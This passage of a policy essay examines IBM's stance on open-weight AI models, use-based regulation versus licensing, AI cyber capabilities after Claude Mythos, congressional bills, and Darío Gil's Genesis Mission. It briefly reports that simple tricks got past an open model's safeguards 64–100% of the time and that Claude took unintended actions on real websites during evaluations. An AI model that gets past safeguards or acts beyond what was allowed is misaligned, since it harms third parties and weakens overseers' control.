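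Open weights spread the use of AI more than they spread the ability to build it. In early December 2026 the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the best American one was Amazon's Ergo. So a small number of well-funded developers still decide what everyone else can download. Krishna said in November 2026 that China was about six months ahead in open-weight models. Cox admits that the United States and China don't trust each other's models. He hopes that disclosing training data will help, but developers in both countries would have to do it.

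### Models that a business can adapt

Gil aimed his 2024 keynote mostly at companies. He estimated that developers had already used nearly all public data to train their models, but less than 1% of the data that businesses hold. He urged companies to put their own data into a model "that you own and control". Cox adds that a company using an open model can avoid depending on a single supplier and can legally change the model however it likes.

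Raghavan used the slogan "small is the new big" to argue that developers can get advanced results from small models built for particular tasks, which run on ordinary hardware. Krishna wrote in 2025 that such models had cut the cost of running AI by up to 30 times in IBM's own work.

Their best argument is that a bank or hospital using an open model can keep confidential records on its own machines, and no supplier can change or withdraw the model. But quality is a problem. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the research group Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, and the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined ones. Futurum Group also warned that companies using open software have to maintain it themselves, with no vendor to help when it breaks.

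IBM earns money by being that vendor. Its AI business had more than $4 billion in annual recurring revenue in the first quarter of 2026 (Millward, 2026, *In The Age Of AI, 'Who Do You Want To Trust?'*). When good models are free, customers have more to spend on the software and consultants that make those models useful. IBM sells closed models too. In August it announced a "joint go-to-market partnership" with OpenAI, in which IBM's consultants would build OpenAI's models into their products and services (IBM, 2026). These interests don't make the research heads wrong, but Padilla's suspicion of his rivals' motives applies to IBM as well.

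IBM also has less to fear from openness because its models are small. The newest Granite language models have 3, 8 or 30 billion parameters, according to *IBM lance Granite 4.2, les tout derniers grands modèles de langage*, from the French site Developpez.com. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion. A company can use a small model to process its invoices even if nobody publishes the most capable systems, so the business case for Granite does not settle whether those systems should be published.

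### Mythos and the gap in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and build complete cyberattacks by itself. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Two days after the announcement, IBM published *Open Source, After Mythos* (Thomas, 2026). Rob Thomas runs IBM's software business and is the company's chief commercial officer, so he was not speaking for IBM Research.

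Thomas accepted that the risks were real and that the instinct to restrict access was understandable. But he argued that once AI becomes basic infrastructure, "security improves more often through scrutiny than through concealment", which makes openness "a design requirement". He also acknowledged that when the underlying technology is open, the money goes to those who apply it best.

Thomas's argument works for flaws inside a system, which more people can find and repair if they can see the system. But Anthropic was mainly worried about what attackers would do with a model that worked well, and Thomas did not say how publishing such a model would stop them.

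A similar model was public within months. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's new open-weight model could also build complete attacks. In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked against Anthropic's protected models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI also found GLM-5.3 close to Mythos, with scores of 160 and 165 on its cybersecurity index. The best closed models had reached 171. In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, Lee and Barry (2026) calculated that gap by finding when closed models had been at GLM-5.3's level.

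The overall gap is smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open-weight model with the first public closed model to match its score on a general index. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December and Ergo was 177.

Both estimates could be too low. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis from earlier in 2026, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the tests with secret questions probably measure the gap better.

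IBM's customers can easily accept open models that are a few months behind closed ones. Krishna said in the autumn that open-weight models cost 10 to 25% as much per token (a word or piece of a word) as the leading closed ones, according to *Les modèles d'IA ouvert sont aussi performants à 90 %*. The gap matters to people worried about misuse because it is the time defenders have to prepare. Glasswing's members used that time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

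Finding a flaw protects users only once they install the repair. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to study Firefox repairs that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. This complicates Thomas's argument, because attackers can learn from open repairs too.

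Nathan Lambert, who writes in favour of open models, had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been open from the start. After "Black October", a rush of announcements of serious software flaws, he largely stood by this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), but admitted he was nervous about it. He pointed out that an attacker needs more than a flaw to do harm, and that companies were working hard to fix the flaws.

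Lambert's position seems reasonable for software, where harm has so far been serious but manageable. It is less reassuring for Sutskever's example, because nobody can quickly repair the harm from a biological weapon.

IBM still supports open models. Krishna predicted in November that open-weight models would process 80% of all tokens within three to five years, according to EconoTimes' *IBM CEO Says Open-Weight Models Could Handle 80% of All Tokens* (2026). Jay Gambetta, the current director of Research, appears to have said little in public about the dispute, and Raghavan appears to have said little since Mythos. The laboratory still releases models under Gambetta. *A rough guide for going back to the Moon* (Martineau, 2026) describes one for mapping the Moon, which the laboratory built with NASA and published in September.

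## What they have asked of lawmakers, and Gil's work in government

Use-based regulation sets rules for AI systems according to what people do with them and how risky that use is. A licensing regime requires developers to get the government's permission before they build or release a model.

Suppose a developer wants to publish an open-weight model that a shop would use to draft marketing text and a bank would use to decide who gets a loan. Under use-based rules, the developer can publish freely. The shop only has to obey ordinary advertising law, while the bank might have to test the model for bias, keep records and explain each loan it denies. Under a licensing regime, an official first decides whether anyone may have the model. If the official refuses, neither the shop nor the bank gets it. Even if the official agrees, the bank could still lend unfairly, so a country might want both kinds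 of rule.

IBM wants use-based rules and opposes licensing.

### IBM's three requests

Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive and a former director of IBM Research, set out the company's position in an undated essay. He urged Congress to pass "smart regulation now" and made three requests.

He wanted lawmakers to regulate risky uses of AI, not algorithms, because the same technology can be harmless in one setting and damaging in another, such as lending or elections. He compared AI with computer chips, saying that governments had never licensed the invention of a chip but did regulate when, where and how people used it. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because the United States has also regulated chips by capability. The export rules it introduced in 2022 restricted sales of AI chips to China according to how powerful the chips were.

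Krishna also wanted developers and users of AI to be accountable for harm. In his view, a company that uses AI in hiring should still be subject to discrimination law, and a developer whose financial algorithm promotes fraud should be liable. He called Section 230, the American law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post, "a cautionary tale". Open models make this request harder to meet. Granite's Apache 2.0 licence disclaims the developer's liability as far as the law allows, so Congress would have to decide what the developer of an open model still owes to people harmed by it.

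Finally, he asked governments not to license AI. He argued that licences would raise costs, put small companies and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and strengthen the few firms that could afford to comply. He suggested that governments fund shared research resources instead.

### Cox's testimony on AI in finance

On 30 July 2025, David Cox, then vice president for AI models at IBM Research, presented these ideas to the Senate banking subcommittee that handles securities, insurance and investment.

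Cox (2025), in *Testimony of David Cox*, began by describing how language models change banks' use of AI. Banks previously had to collect data and train a new model for each task, so AI was only worth the effort for tasks with plenty of data and a high expected return. A developer can adapt an already trained language model with a little data or just a written instruction, and Cox called such a model "an AI Swiss Army knife". He expected financial firms to use language models for compliance records, long contracts, complaints and customer service. He added that smaller, specialised models can beat large ones at jobs such as fraud detection, where a decision may be needed within microseconds.

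He named several risks:

- Large models use a lot of energy and are expensive to run.
- Few developers are open about their training data, though banks and their regulators may need to know what it was.
- Employees may give confidential data to a cloud supplier that nobody has vetted.

But he told the senators that "one of the biggest risks" was that industry would adopt AI too slowly, much as Banavar and Kenny had argued nearly a decade earlier.

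Cox asked Congress to rely on existing regulators where it could and to avoid "unduly burdensome" new rules. Finance suits this approach because American law already bans discrimination in lending and requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a model makes the decision. Where new rules were necessary, Cox wanted them to reflect the risk of each use and the role of each organisation. He said the rules for a model that summarises company filings should differ from those for one that trades by itself.

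He also recommended government support for open models, which he said regulators and academics could inspect. He quoted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for a "supportive environment" for such models but left developers to decide whether to release their models. Finally, he wanted companies to be able to find out what data a model had been trained on, which decisions it had influenced and what safeguards were in place.

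The transparency proposal is sensible but vague, because Cox did not say whether the law should force developers to disclose their training data. IBM could comply with such a rule more easily than most of its rivals because it already documents Granite's data. Cox also left out Krishna's request on liability and did not discuss how criminals might use a released model. Leaving out criminal use matters less for banks, which are identifiable and supervised, than for the anonymous people who can download the same model.

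Alessandro Curioni, director of IBM Research Europe, had been more careful in February 2024, as the European Union was finishing its AI Act. In *Why protecting an open AI ecosystem should be a cornerstone*, he called regulation "crucial" but thought the technology would outpace it. He wanted companies to monitor their models, data and results continuously, which he called "dynamic governance", and he wanted outside experts to be able to examine open systems. He named IBM's own software as a tool for this.

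Curioni wrote that he was "not saying that all AI should be open", and that open "does not mean ungoverned". He did not say which systems should stay closed. His plan also depends on each user of an open model doing the monitoring.

### Dangers that come before any regulated use

A use-based rule works only when there is a use to regulate. As Cox's comparison with a Swiss Army knife illustrates, a developer cannot list everything people will do with a general-purpose model. A model that can build cyberattacks is useful to both a bank's security team and a thief. The law already forbids the theft, but the thief will ignore it, and a prosecutor can act only after the crime.

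A model can also cause harm before it has any customers. Claude took some of its unintended actions on real websites during Anthropic's own evaluations, when no bank, hospital or employer was using it, so rules for lending or medicine would not have applied.

Krishna would reply that licensing favours large firms. Cost is a weaker objection if the rule covers only the most capable models, whose developers already spend enormous sums. The effect on openness is a stronger objection, because open developers, unlike closed ones, cannot promise a regulator that they will police their users. An honest licensing official might therefore refuse the most capable open models, however cheap the application was. Whether that is a flaw in licensing or its main benefit depends on how much damage the models could do.

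Krishna's position has softened a little. In a 2026 interview reported in Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*, he said that too many regulations would be "terrible" but that too few might also lead to bad outcomes. He still praised banking regulators for approaching AI by use case. The government was by then examining models from companies such as Google and Microsoft for national security risks, which he accepted as long as officials decided "within a few days or a few weeks". He feared a "bloated bureaucracy" that would make the United States lose the AI race.

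Krishna made these remarks as chief executive, more than six years after he had stopped running the laboratory, and no one at IBM Research appears to have repeated them. They also leave a gap in IBM's position. A security review examines the model itself, whatever its eventual use, and would be close to a licence if it could stop a release. Krishna did not say whether the reviewers should have that power.

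### The bills before Congress

In early December 2026, Congress was considering three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main backers | Stage | Distinctive feature |
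|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Introduced on 3 December | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan, for the revised version | First introduced in July, then revised | No binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Discussion draft | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and developers are liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

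The MONITOR Act is the kind of licensing regime that Krishna opposed in his essay. Senator Schiff had argued for binding rules in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), because developers were losing control of AI agents. He was glad that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". That would alarm anyone who shares IBM's worry about regulatory capture. But companies would also ask for rules if they believed the danger was real, so their support proves little either way.

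The FRONTIER Act shows how lawmakers can meet some of IBM's objections. The July version based developers' duties on their size and concentrated on the largest developers and most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The duties included independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. Rules like these would have placed little burden on a small open-source project. But the revised bill would let the government block a dangerous model, which goes well beyond regulating how models are used.

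The SAFE AI Act overlaps with IBM's request for accountability because it would hold developers responsible for some of the harm their models cause. IBM and its researchers do not appear to have taken a public position on any of the three proposals.

The government is already moving in this direction. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. A White House body called the SI Force has also told developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

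Use-based rules seem right for most of what IBM's customers do. They are not enough for the few models that could help someone carry out a major attack, which also seem to need some check before release. IBM's objection to licensing is still a good reason to keep that check narrow and quick.

### What Gil told the Senate

Darío Gil made requests of the government and later went on to run part of it. He was still director of IBM Research at his Senate hearing on 10 April 2025.

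Gil told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources that AI was advancing faster than anything he had seen in a career of more than 25 years, and that he expected it to turn decades of discovery into years (transcript in *Griffith and Gil Nominations*, 2026). He borrowed Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's comparison of advanced AI to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He wanted the United States to build a quantum supercomputer that corrects its own errors before the end of the decade, and he hoped AI would shorten the development of fusion power by decades. He called the national laboratories the world's greatest platform for discovery in the physical sciences.

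The danger Gil described to senators was losing to China, and he mentioned none from AI itself in his opening statement. He warned that "the consequences will be terrible" if a rival got ahead in AI, quantum computing and fusion, according to *DOE Science Nominee Bullish on AI, Quantum, and Fusion* (McKenzie, 2025). He promised to protect the laboratories' most sensitive technology from theft.

He also gave his "total commitment" to open science at the laboratories, including those that work on nuclear weapons. He argued that the freedom to do open research helps them attract and keep good scientists. Separately, Nextgov's *Trump taps IBM's Darío Gil for Energy's undersecretary for science and innovation* noted in January 2025 that he had spoken in favour of open model weights, particularly for government research. His two aims conflict to some extent, because people in China can download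 an open-weight model as easily as Americans can.

### The Genesis Mission

As Under Secretary for Science, Gil advises the energy secretary on science and technology. His office is the largest federal sponsor of basic research in the physical sciences and supports all 17 national laboratories, according to the Department of Energy's *Darío Gil*. Its programmes include advanced computing, fusion, particle physics and biological research. The job gives him a great deal of influence over how American scientists use AI, but it doesn't make him a regulator of AI companies.

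His main project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The next month, Gil (2025) told the House science committee in *Testimony of the Honorable Dr. Darío Gil* that the mission would connect the government's supercomputers, AI systems, future quantum computers, scientific instruments and data in one platform. The goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, though Gil did not say how anyone would measure that.

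The idea is to run research in a loop. An AI system proposes a hypothesis and designs an experiment, a robotic laboratory carries it out, and the system uses the results to choose the next experiment. In *Darío Gil* (Nuwer, 2026), Gil also described how scientists can train an AI model on the results of slow, trusted computer simulations so that it gives an answer in a fraction of the time.

Gil also set nearer targets in Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026): reliable quantum computers by 2028, commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s, and 100,000 trained scientists and engineers within ten years.

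The money has come in stages, and it is hard to add up because some of the announcements may overlap:

- In December 2025 Gil announced a first $320 million in programmes, according to FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals*.
- A later call for research teams offered $293 million. Gil said it drew more than 5,000 proposals, a record for the department.
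- In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed research. The mission had no defined budget when it began, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*.
- In October 11 partners committed $2.4 billion, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, makes clear that this consists of AI tools and credits for computing time, so it is not a cash budget that scientists can spend as they like.

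Wilkinson reports that more of the first 278 team awards included companies than any other group, such as universities or national laboratories. More than a dozen federal agencies now take part, and in June the department agreed to a $1 billion information-sharing partnership with Japan.

By October the mission had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Twelve of them shared $159 million in larger, second-phase awards. One team is building a detailed computer model of an experimental fusion machine, and another plans to expand a database of RNA structures fivefold so that AI can learn from it. Gil said the second-phase teams had "already demonstrated what is possible". So far the mission's record consists mainly of awards, partnerships and plans. One year is too short to judge a ten-year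 goal, and the number of projects is little evidence of whether science has become more productive.

Critics are mostly worried about the rest of the science budget. At the December 2025 hearing, Representative Deborah Ross, a Democrat, was enthusiastic about the mission but said the administration had cancelled billions of dollars in grants and dismissed "world-class scientists". The administration had also proposed cutting the budget of the department's Office of Science by 7%, according to the American Institute of Physics. Other Democrats asked about energy costs and data privacy, MeriTalk reported.

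Gil had promised senators that he would follow Congress's directions on spending. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), he disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis.

### Whether Gil's views changed in office

Gil argued for open models at IBM and still supports them in government, where he is in a position to fund them. On 7 August 2026 his department launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative, which the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) lists among the mission's announcements. Companies, national laboratories and universities will develop open-weight foundation models for science under the initiative, according to DeepTech's *美国AI4S战略进入实施阶段，能源部牵头打造“创世纪”开放科学大模型* (2026).

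He has said much less about regulation. He told Axios in *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) that the government's posture towards AI should be "much more proactive". The law he asked Congress to pass would make the Genesis Mission permanent rather than set safety rules, and he also wanted more money for research. He does not appear to have said whether the government should license advanced models, even though the administration he works for is now vetting them.

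He has not said much about AI safety either. In his December 2025 testimony he spoke of building "self-improving AI models" for science and did not discuss how the department would control them. In June 2026 he advised young scientists to ignore "AI luminaries" who predict that their expertise will become obsolete. His advice was about jobs, not catastrophic risk, but it recalls Kelly's confidence that people would adapt.

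Gil's vocabulary has changed more than his policy. By October 2026 he was talking about "Super Intelligence for science". Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability, but the department uses the term for research tools for tasks such as designing chips and enzymes.

### IBM's work with the department

IBM has a direct interest in one of Gil's priorities, a fault-tolerant quantum computer, which keeps working correctly when errors occur. In September 2026 his department launched a competition to develop one. The target is a machine that can run 100,000 hard operations on 100 logical qubits by late 2028. A logical qubit combines several physical qubits so that the machine can detect and correct errors.

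On 5 November IBM (2026) announced a joint project on error correction with AMD and the Quantum Science Center at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which the department funds. It links IBM's quantum computers, including a 120-qubit processor, to a conventional supercomputer that uses AMD chips. Researchers will use the conventional machine to work out which errors have occurred and compare ways of correcting them. IBM says its experiments have reached 70 logical qubits and 438 hard operations. The department's target is roughly 230 times as many operations. Jay Gambetta, Gil's successor at IBM Research, said the question was now how to speed up error correction, no longer whether it would work.

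There is no sign that Gil had any part in choosing IBM for the Oak Ridge project. But he led IBM's quantum work for years, and he now directs a programme whose goals match IBM's plans. At his Senate hearing, Gil answered "No" when the chairman asked whether he had any holdings or interests that could create a conflict of interest or the appearance of one.

That answer does not establish whether he still had a financial interest in IBM when he took office, or whether he agreed to stay out of decisions that affect the company. Nominees normally settle such questions in a written ethics agreement, but it is unclear what Gil's agreement required. These questions matter more now than in April 2025 because the department is choosing which quantum computing projects to support.
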